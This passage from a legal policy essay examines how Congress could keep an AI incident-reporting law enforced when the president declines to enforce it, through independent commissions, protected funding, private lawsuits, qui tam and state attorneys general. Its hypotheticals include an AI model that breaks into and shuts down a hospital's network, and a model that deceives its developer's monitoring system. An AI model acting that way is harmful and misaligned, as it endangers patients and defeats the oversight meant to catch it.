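| Approval | Starting one year after enactment, no developer may release a new model until Commerce approves its plan for reporting serious incidents. |

Suppose that for three years after enactment, Commerce issues no rules and approves no plans, and the attorney general sues nobody. In month 18, an AI model that a developer released before the act took effect breaks into a hospital's computer network and shuts it down.

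Under the deadline version, developers can argue that they have nothing to report, because Commerce has not defined a serious incident. Someone with standing could sue to force Commerce to write the rule, but the challengers in the Yucca Mountain case waited three years from their first lawsuit to a court order. At the end of year three, developers may have reported nothing, and a later attorney general would have little basis to penalize them.

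Under the default version, the definition applies from month 12, so the developer must report the hospital breach. If the developer doesn't, the government has about five years to sue, until roughly month 78. Some developers would probably report to avoid being sued. But the reports go to Commerce, where nobody reads them, so hospitals using the same model may never learn of the danger.

With the fixed definition, developers have to publish their reports, so hospitals, insurers and journalists can use them without Commerce's help. This works much better in practice than the default version, though a developer could still hide the breach. The definition could also become too narrow, because Commerce has the power to add new kinds of incident but is doing nothing. For example, if a model in year three deceived its developer's monitoring system without causing a death or security breach, the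 developer would not have to report it.

The approval version puts the most pressure on Commerce. From month 12 to month 36, no developer may lawfully release a new model. The companies would almost certainly demand approvals or a change in the law long before month 36, and some might release models anyway. The clause does not address the hospital breach, because that model was already on the market, so Congress would need a separate reporting duty for existing models.

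Suppose that in month 37 the administration moves from neglecting the act to trying to defeat it. Under the deadline or default version, Commerce could issue a rule covering only incidents that kill at least 100 people. Opponents could challenge the rule, but it might apply while the case continued. Under the approval version, Commerce could approve every developer's plan in a day. Only the fixed definition would remain unchanged unless Congress amended it. But the attorney general could promise not to sue anyone who ignored it, and under the act as written, nobody else could sue for the penalty.

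## Whether independent agencies and protected funding can keep enforcement going

Congress could let someone other than the attorney general sue under the Incident Act. For most of the past century, it gave such powers to commissions whose members the president could not freely dismiss, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection for most of them. Congress has also tried to keep agencies working by protecting their funding. The main test of that approach is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance laws against banks and other lenders.

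### The independent commission

In 1887, Congress created a five-member commission to regulate railroads and let the president remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same words for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. FTC commissioners served seven-year terms, and no more than three of the five could belong to the same party.

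President Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, in 1933 without giving a cause. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and did not use the president's power. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies.

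The protection slowed presidents down more than it stopped them, because they still filled vacancies and usually chose the chair and influenced the budget. The FTC's priorities shifted with each change of administration from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. A protected commission could also neglect the law on its own, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it abandoned its review of Yucca Mountain.

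### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, as outgoing chairs customarily do, which left the commission evenly split. In March, while the Senate was still considering a replacement, Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

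The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, who has to rely on other officials to execute the laws. If the president cannot dismiss those officials, he argued, voters cannot fairly hold the president responsible for what they do. Roberts relied on the debates of 1789, when the First Congress treated the power to dismiss department heads as already belonging to the president, and on *Myers*, the 1926 case about the postmaster.

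Roberts then looked at the FTC's work under some 80 statutes. The agency writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them in its own proceedings, and sues for penalties in federal court. In 1935 the Court had called such work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", but Roberts considered all of it executive.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal from office only in connection with impeachment, and that Parliament had often limited the English Crown's power to dismiss officials. Before ratification, Alexander Hamilton had assured the public that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts answered that Hamilton may have used "displace" to mean "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton clearly thought removal was an executive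 power. Sotomayor also argued that more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent commissions, and that *Myers* concerned a law requiring the Senate's consent to a dismissal rather than a good reason for it.

The Take Care Clause requires presidents to see that the laws are executed, and Roberts thought they must be able to dismiss officials to do so. Sotomayor thought the Court had turned that duty into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". On enforcement, her argument is stronger. Under the old statute, a president who wanted the FTC to do its job could already remove a commissioner for neglect of duty. The ruling mainly helps presidents who disagree with how a commissioner is doing the job, including those who want less enforcement.

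### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. In August 2025, Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had claimed two homes as her principal residence on mortgage documents before joining the board. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

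In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The vote was 5–4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that the governors' protection was constitutional because it followed the tradition of the first two national banks, which early Congresses kept out of the president's control. He also held that courts can review whether a president has cause, and that Trump should have shown Cook the evidence and given her a chance to respond.

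Putting an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve probably would not protect the regulator. The Court based the exception on the need to keep monetary policy out of politics, which has nothing to do with AI incidents. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that it is unclear how much executive power even the Federal Reserve may use while its governors have this protection. Congress made the CFPB formally part of the Federal Reserve System, but in 2020 the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss its director at will.

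### An AI commission after *Slaughter*

If Congress moved enforcement of the Incident Act to the FTC, or to a new commission whose five members could be dismissed only for cause, that protection would be invalid. A court would probably leave the rest of the act in force, as the Supreme Court did in its earlier removal cases. The commission could still sue developers, but the president could dismiss any member who voted to sue. An office in the Commerce Department, such as the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would be equally exposed to dismissals by the president.

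Fixed terms and party-balance rules do little without protection from dismissal. Sotomayor noted that a president can defeat a balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, or reduce a commission to its chair. The FTC had only two members left when the Court ruled. Trump has also fired Democrats from agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Similar firings could leave an AI commission without a quorum.

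A president could also use the commission selectively, ignoring one developer's failure to report an incident while having the commission sue a competitor for a similar failure. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that presidents can now combine the powers of many agencies against a business they dislike. He added that Congress will find it hard to take such powers back, because a president can veto the attempt. Congress could reduce that problem by writing an expiry date for the commission's powers into a new law.

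A separate commission might still be useful under an indifferent president. Its members would have no job other than handling AI incidents, whereas the Commerce Department could easily neglect that work in favor of trade. But the commission would offer little protection against a hostile president.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw its funding from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without a new vote each year. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that the government may spend only money Congress has appropriated. In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2. It held that an appropriation has to identify a source of money and a purpose, but does not have to be renewed annually.

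The ruling protected the bureau from a Congress unwilling to fund it, but the bureau's director could still decline the money, because the statute requires the Federal Reserve to transfer whatever amount the director considers reasonably necessary. In February 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, became the bureau's acting director. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment and ordered the staff to stop nearly all work. The bureau then began dropping lawsuits it had filed.

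Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half in July 2025. That November, the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully pay the bureau while the Federal Reserve had no profits. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and Vought requested more money in January 2026.

The fight over the bureau's staff has lasted longer. The employees' union and other groups sued, and in March 2025 the same judge temporarily barred mass dismissals. The administration had tried to cut up to 90% of the workforce, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). A year later, the administration proposed cutting about two-thirds instead and asked for permission to start immediately.

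On June 19, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the administration carry out the CFPB job cuts immediately, but it did not rule them out for good. Accounts of the order otherwise differ slightly. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) describes it as upholding the 2025 injunction. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reports that the appeals court sent the new plan to the trial judge for review, and that the plan would remove about half of the remaining employees.

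The lawsuits have kept trained staff in place, so a later director would not have to spend years rebuilding the agency. But an order against dismissals does not require the bureau to investigate a lender, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* a court would rarely order it to bring a particular case. For an AI office, Congress could at least require a fixed transfer each quarter, so that the head of the office could not refuse the money.

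### Withholding appropriated money

If an AI office depends on ordinary appropriations, the president may also try to withhold its money. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after President Nixon withheld money it had appropriated. A president who wants to cancel spending must now ask Congress, and may hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while it decides. If Congress does not approve, the president must release the money.

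In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire on September 30. He could then hold the money until it expired, even if Congress never voted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, considers this tactic illegal. The administration's defenders reply that the Impoundment Control Act sets no earlier deadline for a request.

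In September, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit by aid groups continued. The Court thought the 1974 act probably prevented private groups from suing to get the money released. The act does allow the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, to sue, but that has almost never happened.

Congress could make the Incident Act's money available until spent, so that a president could not cancel it by waiting for it to expire. The office might still go without staff for four years, but the next president would have the money to hire them. Congress could also let groups sue if withholding the money harms them, although they would need standing.

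### Confirmation, staff, fees and reports

Several other common safeguards survive *Slaughter*, and a president could get around each of them.

| Provision in the Incident Act | How it would help | What an unwilling president could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed head | Senators could question a nominee about enforcement and reject one who opposed it. | Leave the post vacant, or appoint an acting head whom the Senate had confirmed for a different job, as Trump did with Vought. |
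| Minimum number of technical staff | A court would have a definite number to enforce. | Hire slowly, choose unqualified people, or give the staff nothing to do. |
| Fees paid by developers | The office would not need a yearly appropriation if Congress let it spend the fees directly. | Fail to collect the fees, or collect them and leave them unspent. |
| Inspector general | An internal investigator could examine why the office had stopped work and tell Congress. | Dismiss the inspector general. |
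| Regular reports to Congress | Members could see how many incidents the office had investigated. | Report late or vaguely, or admit to doing nothing. |

The dismissal of inspectors general under Trump shows how weak a notice requirement can be. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without meeting this requirement. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

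Legal protection for ordinary staff is also less certain than before. Roberts did not decide whether Congress may protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants, but Jones Day expects the ruling to encourage arguments that Congress may not. A law professor interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) agreed that this could happen, although older precedents still protect these workers. Gorsuch noted that the administration had already moved to exempt tens of thousands of positions from the usual civil service protections by classifying them as policy jobs. An engineer who investigates AI incidents could lose protection if their position were reclassified in this way.

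Reports would be most useful if Congress specified the numbers they must contain, such as incidents received, investigations opened and penalties sought. Congress would still have to act on the reports. Trump had to report his air pollution exemptions to Congress, but he continued to grant them.

### Fact-finding without executive power

Congress has more freedom to protect people who only gather information. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". He cited an earlier decision that distinguished investigating to inform Congress from suing lawbreakers on the government's behalf, which only the executive may do.

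The GAO already works this way. The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give the comptroller general the power to execute laws, because Congress can remove that official. So the Incident Act could direct the GAO to inspect developers' records each year and publish a list of incidents they had failed to report, but it could not authorize the GAO to fine them.

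A hostile president could order the Commerce Department to withhold its files from the GAO. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed the GAO's lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, holding that the comptroller general lacked standing. Congress could avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to send incident reports to the GAO and Commerce at the same time. A developer could still refuse to cooperate, and the attorney general could decline to penalize it. The president also nominates each new comptroller general, subject to the Senate's consent, and could choose someone with little interest in AI.

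Alternatively, the act could require each developer to hire an outside auditor and publish the results. The president could not dismiss the auditors or cut their budget, since the developers would hire and pay them. But this would also give auditors a reason to please the companies they examine. If the government licensed the auditors, an unwilling administration could license only weak ones, or none. It could also ignore developers that skipped the audit, though insurers and large customers might still insist on one.

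Neither the GAO nor an auditor could penalize a developer for hiding an incident. But a published finding could give an injured person or a state the evidence for a lawsuit, if Congress let them sue without the attorney general's permission.

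## Letting private people enforce the law

A president can order the attorney general not to sue a company, but cannot give that order to the company's customers, competitors or victims. If Congress had let TikTok's competitors sue its hosting companies, Attorney General Bondi could not have given up the competitors' claims in her letters, and Oracle might have kept the app offline. Supporters of private rights of action therefore argue that a law is more likely to remain effective under an executive unwilling to enforce it if other people can sue those who break it.

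Private lawsuits only help when someone has broken the law. If a president validly waives a company's duty, or an agency defines it narrowly, the company has done nothing that anyone can sue over. That is why the groups opposing Trump's air pollution exemptions had to sue the government rather than the exempted plants.

### Three kinds of private lawsuit

The most familiar kind of private enforcement is a lawsuit for damages by an injured person. Some injuries, such as a loss of privacy, are hard to value, so legislatures sometimes fix an amount in the statute. Many people with the same complaint can combine their claims in a class action, which makes small claims worth a lawyer's time.

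People who do not seek money for themselves can bring a citizen suit. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, anyone may sue a company that is violating an emission limit, after giving the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice. They cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation in court. A judge can order the company to stop and to pay the citizen's legal fees. Since 1990, judges have also been able to impose penalties, which mostly go to the Treasury.

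In a qui tam lawsuit, a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. The main example is the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against defrauding the government. The whistleblower, known as a relator, files in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator can continue alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's losses plus penalties, and the relator can receive up to 30% of the recovery.

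Congress has relied heavily on private plaintiffs. In *The Litigation State* (2010), the political scientist Sean Farhang counted 1.65 million lawsuits enforcing federal statutes over about a decade, 97% of them brought by private parties. He found that Congress was more likely to encourage private lawsuits when it disagreed with the president, because it did not trust the president's agencies to carry out its laws. The TikTok law does not fit this pattern. Congress left its enforcement entirely to the attorney general, even though Republicans controlled the House and a Democrat was president. Farhang's findings help explain why Congress chooses private enforcement, but they do not show that it works better.

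### Biometric privacy in Illinois, Texas and Washington

Three states' laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, offer a rough test of private enforcement. All three restrict how companies collect the data, but only Illinois let individuals sue when it passed its law.

| State | Who can sue | Amount for each violation | Lawsuits | Largest settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2008) | People whose rights a company violates | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or deliberate | About two a year through 2016, then 427 in 2024 | $650 million from Facebook |
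| Texas (2001) | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 | None until 2022 | $1.4 billion from Meta |
| Washington (2017) | Attorney general | Consumer protection penalties | No major public case | None of comparable size |

The Illinois figures come from *DMCAR Trend #4*, a review by Maatman and Riley, lawyers at a firm that defends companies. The review also counts 362 lawsuits in 2022 and 417 in 2023. Facebook settled in 2021 over a tool that recognized faces in users' photos, after a judge rejected its first offer of $550 million. Google later agreed to pay $100 million over a similar tool.

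Texas acted much later. Its law dates from 2001, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, although it has been in its current place in the state code only since 2009. Companies had little reason to fear it, and some treated it as a "paper tiger", according to ZwillGen, another law firm. In February 2022 the attorney general sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same practices as the Illinois case. The complaint mentioned the $650 million settlement, according to Thompson Coburn. Meta settled in 2024, and in 2025 Google paid Texas $1.375 billion over alleged violations of this law and others (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025).

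The comparison between Illinois and Texas is weaker evidence for private lawsuits than it first appears. Illinois's law was also hardly used for eight years, so the right to sue was not enough until lawyers saw how much money the cases could bring. When Texas acted, its two settlements totaled $2.775 billion, far more than any Illinois case produced, though Texas has more than twice as many people and can seek larger penalties.

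The laws also differ in what they prohibit. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Texas's law covers only data captured for a commercial purpose and requires consent, while Illinois's requires a written release. Washington's law is weaker still. The Washington State Legislature (2017) made it enforceable "solely by the attorney general", but also excluded data generated from photographs, so Facebook's tool would probably have been legal there anyway. A lawyer quoted by Biometric Update called the law "much more industry-friendly" than Illinois's. The lack of major cases in Washington is therefore weak evidence about how willing its attorney general is to enforce the law.

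The timing of the Facebook cases is better evidence. In November 2021, months after the Illinois settlement and before Texas sued, Facebook announced that it would shut down the tool and delete more than a billion face templates, according to EFF, a digital rights group that favors private lawsuits. Regulators were also pressing Facebook, so the settlement may not have been the only reason. But private plaintiffs in Illinois had obtained a large payment before Texas brought its first case under an older law, and their success probably encouraged Texas to sue.

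### Who can sue in federal court

An Illinois-style right to sue would be harder to use in federal court, where Congress cannot remove the need for standing. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) concerned a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from part of the Endangered Species Act. The act let "any person" sue over a violation. The Supreme Court held that two members of an environmental group lacked standing because, although they had visited the habitats of threatened animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back, they had no definite plans to do so. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress could not turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a right that anyone could enforce, because that would transfer the president's duty under the Take Care Clause to the courts.

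Standing limits lawsuits against companies as well as lawsuits against the government like *Lujan*. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file required reports on its hazardous chemicals, then filed them after an environmental group gave notice of a lawsuit. The Court held that the group lacked standing, partly because the penalties would go to the Treasury and could not remedy any harm the group had suffered from the late reports. A citizen suit under the Incident Act could easily fail in the same way. A developer could hide incidents for years, report them when somebody threatened to sue, and avoid a penalty.

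Courts are more likely to let citizens sue when a violation is continuing and affects them personally. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people had stopped swimming and fishing in a South Carolina river because a company was discharging mercury into it. The Supreme Court let them seek penalties, even though the money would go to the Treasury, because penalties could deter the company from polluting again.

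The Court tightened the rules for damages in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had placed alerts on people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals, after comparing only first and last names. A car dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of one of these alerts. He sued for himself and 8,184 others under a federal law that required credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures and provided fixed damages.

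All 8,185 class members had misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to businesses during the relevant period. The Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 had standing to sue over the careless procedures. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared an unsent report to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The Court also held that a risk of future harm does not by itself support a claim for damages, although a sufficiently imminent risk may support a court order to prevent the harm. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had created a personal right to accurate procedures and that TransUnion had violated it.

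### Suing on the government's behalf

Qui tam lawsuits avoid much of the standing problem. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court reasoned that the government can assign part of its claim to a relator, the private person who sues, who can then rely on the government's injury. The Court said that injury included both the violation of the government's laws and its loss of money. Congress could rely on this reasoning to let an engineer sue a developer for the Incident Act's penalties and keep a share, even if the hidden incident never harmed the engineer.

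But the constitutionality of qui tam is disputed. In 2019 a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov, accused her employer and related companies of using false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. A federal trial judge in Florida dismissed the case in 2024, holding that relators were federal officers whom the president had not appointed. The Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision on September 1, 2026, holding that a relator is not an officer because the role lasts for one case, passes to nobody else and pays only if the case succeeds (Law.co, *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, 2026).

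The appeals court sent two harder questions back to the trial judge: whether relators use power that belongs only to the president, and whether the president has enough control over them. Three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in such arguments. In March 2026, another appeals court heard a similar challenge to a $1.64 billion jury award, and it later referred the parties to mediation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Challengers can now also cite *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court treated suing for penalties as an executive power. But every federal appeals court to rule on the matter so far has upheld the False Claims Act.

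Even if qui tam survives, a hostile executive branch can stop a case. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at a contractor running sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported violations of the trial's rules and later sued, alleging that Pfizer had given the government false data. The government at first declined to take over the case, but after she revised her claims, it stepped in to have the case dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies. A federal appeals court approved the dismissal on November 13, 2026. Judge Willett (2026) wrote in the court's opinion that the claims remain "the Government's to control".

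Jackson's claims may have been weak, since the trial judge had already dismissed an earlier version. But judges must grant a government request to dismiss in all but the most exceptional cases, so a president who opposed the Incident Act could probably end a strong case too. Congress could take away the government's power to dismiss, which would make a qui tam clause more useful against nonenforcement. But that would also make the clause more likely to be unconstitutional, because courts have relied on government control when upholding the False Claims Act.

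### State courts

State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an Illinois amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without the notice and consent that state law required. She did not allege that anyone had misused the thumbprint. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed, because the law allowed people to sue over a violation of their rights without proving further harm. The court thought making people wait for such harm would defeat the law's preventive purpose, since nobody can replace a stolen thumbprint.

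Justice Thomas pointed out in *TransUnion* that closing the federal courts to these cases could leave them to state courts. Congress can generally let people bring federal claims in state court, so an Incident Act could expressly allow these suits there. This would not work in every state, because some apply tests for who can sue that are similar to the federal one. A developer could also still argue that Congress had given away the president's power to enforce the law.

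Texas's 2021 abortion law shows how strongly the threat of private lawsuits can deter people. The law barred state officials from enforcing it but let almost anyone sue, for at least $10,000, a person who performed or assisted an abortion after cardiac activity was detectable. The number of abortions in Texas fell by about half in the law's first month, although hardly anyone sued. An official's promise not to enforce the law could not protect the clinics, unlike TikTok's hosts. But when a man with no connection to the patient sued a doctor, a state judge dismissed the case because the man had not been injured, so the law did not guarantee that every volunteer could enforce it.

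### Objections to private enforcement

Companies object, with reason, that fixed damages can grow out of proportion to the harm. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company could owe damages for every scan of the same person's fingerprint. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 employees. In 2024 the legislature addressed the problem by limiting each person to one recovery, without taking away the right to sue. Maatman and Riley count only 150 lawsuits in 2025. A federal appeals court has since applied the limit to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

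Another common complaint is that lawyers settle for terms that do little for their clients. Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, faced lawsuits under several states' laws, and settled for the value of a 23% stake in the company, estimated at $51.75 million. The lawyers could collect up to 39.1% of that, according to the National Law Review, and the settlement did not require Clearview to stop any of its practices. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented people objecting to the deal, argued that class members might get no money.

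In July 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the settlement's approval. Hamilton (2026), the judge who wrote the opinion, objected that the settlement favored residents of certain states and left "the most meager benefits" for everyone else, who had no representative of their own. He saw nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or omitting an order to stop. Judges can therefore catch some bad settlements, though the trial judge had approved this one. Government settlements have similar weaknesses. Texas had asked for the destruction of Meta's models trained on Texans' biometric data, but EFF notes that the $1.4 billion settlement did not require it.

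Arbitration clauses are a more serious obstacle. Companies often require customers and workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law generally overrides state attempts to protect class actions from such clauses. Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which thousands of people file nearly identical claims. The company may owe millions of dollars in fees even if the claims are weak, and Squire Patton Boggs, a firm that defends companies, considers this a way to force settlements. Congress could forbid developers to use arbitration clauses in Incident Act cases, as it did for sexual harassment claims in 2022, but a state could not do so as easily.

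Finally, Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *TransUnion* that private plaintiffs "are not accountable to the people" and do not have to pursue the public interest. They may sue rich companies over harmless mistakes and ignore dangerous conduct that would bring them little money. These are good reasons to limit what plaintiffs can collect and to let the government join their cases, but weaker reasons to give the president sole power to sue, since an elected Congress passed the law.

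### When nobody is injured until the disaster

Private lawsuits are much less useful against catastrophic AI risk than against privacy violations, because a developer that fails to report an incident or skips a safety test may harm nobody for years and then harm many people at once. Before the disaster, most people would have only a fear of future harm, which would rarely give them standing in federal court. They also would not know about an incident the developer had hidden.

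Fixed damages spare a plaintiff from proving how much money an unreported incident cost, but the plaintiff must still show a concrete injury. Congress could improve plaintiffs' chances of showing one by giving the right to sue to people whom a report would have helped. If the developer in the earlier hospital example never reported the breach, a second hospital might keep using the model and later have to shut down and check its own systems. The cost of doing so could give the hospital standing, because a warning might have prevented it. The clause should therefore cover business customers as well as individuals.

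Someone still has to reveal the first incident, often an employee. Whistleblower protection is unusually robust as a private right because an employee who loses a job has an obvious injury and can sue the employer without the attorney general's help. But the suit can still fail on details. Jackson's employer fired her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration, yet she lost her retaliation claim too. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that her complaints were of the kind the False Claims Act protected, or that her employer knew about them.

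Employees also need protection when they report dangers that are legal. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill published in 2026, would protect only people who report violations of federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this a serious defect because a developer could create a grave risk without breaking any law, and because state laws already protect employees who report violations. Bullock preferred Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect people who tell the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. That protection should extend to reports made to Congress or a state, since a federal agency might ignore reports if the executive branch is unwilling to enforce the law.

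The act should also let employees take their own cases to court if a federal agency does not decide them in time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud, requires them to complain to the Labor Department first but lets them go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. A similar clause would prevent an agency from delaying a case indefinitely through inaction.

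Rewards could persuade more employees to speak up, particularly those who would lose valuable company stock along with their jobs. But most rewards depend on somebody collecting a penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it recovers in large cases, so they get nothing if it does not act. Under the Incident Act, a reward would be worth little while the attorney general refused to sue, unless the employee could bring a qui tam case and the government let it continue.

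After a disaster, standing is no longer the main problem. The first hospital could sue the developer for negligence under state law, unless Congress had preempted such claims. Congress could also make an earlier failure to report count as evidence of negligence. The prospect of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to be careful now, whoever is president. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the breach, and the developer might argue that the attacker or the hospital's own security was to blame.

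The largest disasters could also cost more than a developer owns. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it may take too little care to prevent harm many times larger. The judge who approved the Clearview settlement worried that the company would run out of money before trial, even though the case involved no physical damage. Congress could require AI developers to carry insurance, as it does for operators of nuclear power plants. Insurers would then have their own reason to demand incident reports and safety tests, though they might refuse to cover the worst cases.

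## Letting states enforce the law

Private plaintiffs often have to wait until somebody is hurt, but a state attorney general can usually sue in state court as soon as a company breaks a state law. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general or order one to drop a case. Supporters of state enforcement therefore see the fifty states as the best protection against a president who ignores technology laws.

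### Fifty other executives

If Congress had let state attorneys general seek the TikTok law's penalties, Attorney General Bondi's letters would not have been enough to reassure the app's hosts. Oracle would have needed a similar promise from every state, and at least one would probably have refused.

Voters in 43 states elect their attorney general, so most attorneys general do not answer to their governor. They also belong to different parties, which makes them unlikely to all protect the same company. Florida's Republican attorney general was apparently the first to sue OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, and California's Democratic attorney general sued it about five months later.

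States can pass and enforce their own laws unless Congress preempts them, but they can enforce a federal law only if Congress lets them. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI, leave state AI laws in force, and give states full authority to enforce the federal rules (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

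### State enforcement of a federal law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. The FTC writes the detailed rules and enforces them. A state attorney general may also sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents, for damages or for an order to stop the violation. The state must normally notify the FTC first, and the FTC may join the case. Once the FTC has sued a company, no state may sue that company for the same violation until the federal case ends.

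States made little use of this power at first. Texas brought an early case against two websites in 2007. In 2018, New York collected $4.95 million from Oath, the company that had absorbed AOL, over advertising on children's sites. The next year, New York and the FTC together obtained $170 million from Google over YouTube's handling of children's data, of which New York received $34 million. In 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta, partly under the act.

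These cases show that states can enforce a federal law against very large companies, but not how well they would manage alone, because the FTC has kept enforcing the act under presidents of both parties. An unwilling FTC could weaken its rules, which would leave the states with less to enforce, or it could sue a company and let the case drag on, which would keep the states from suing. If Congress used this model for the Incident Act, it could let states sue whenever a federal case had produced no judgment or settlement within a year.

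Congress cannot force states to help enforce federal law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police run background checks on gun buyers. Justice Antonin Scalia also objected that Congress had given the work to officials the president did not control. A developer could combine that objection with *Trump v. Slaughter* to argue that only the president's appointees may sue for federal penalties. But states have sued under federal antitrust law for decades, and unlike the police in *Printz*, they chose to do so.

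### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened experts to propose a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

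New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An office in the Department of Financial Services has opened registration for developers and will oversee incident reporting, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The governor appoints the department's head, but voters elect the attorney general, who could still investigate and sue if the department neglected the reports.

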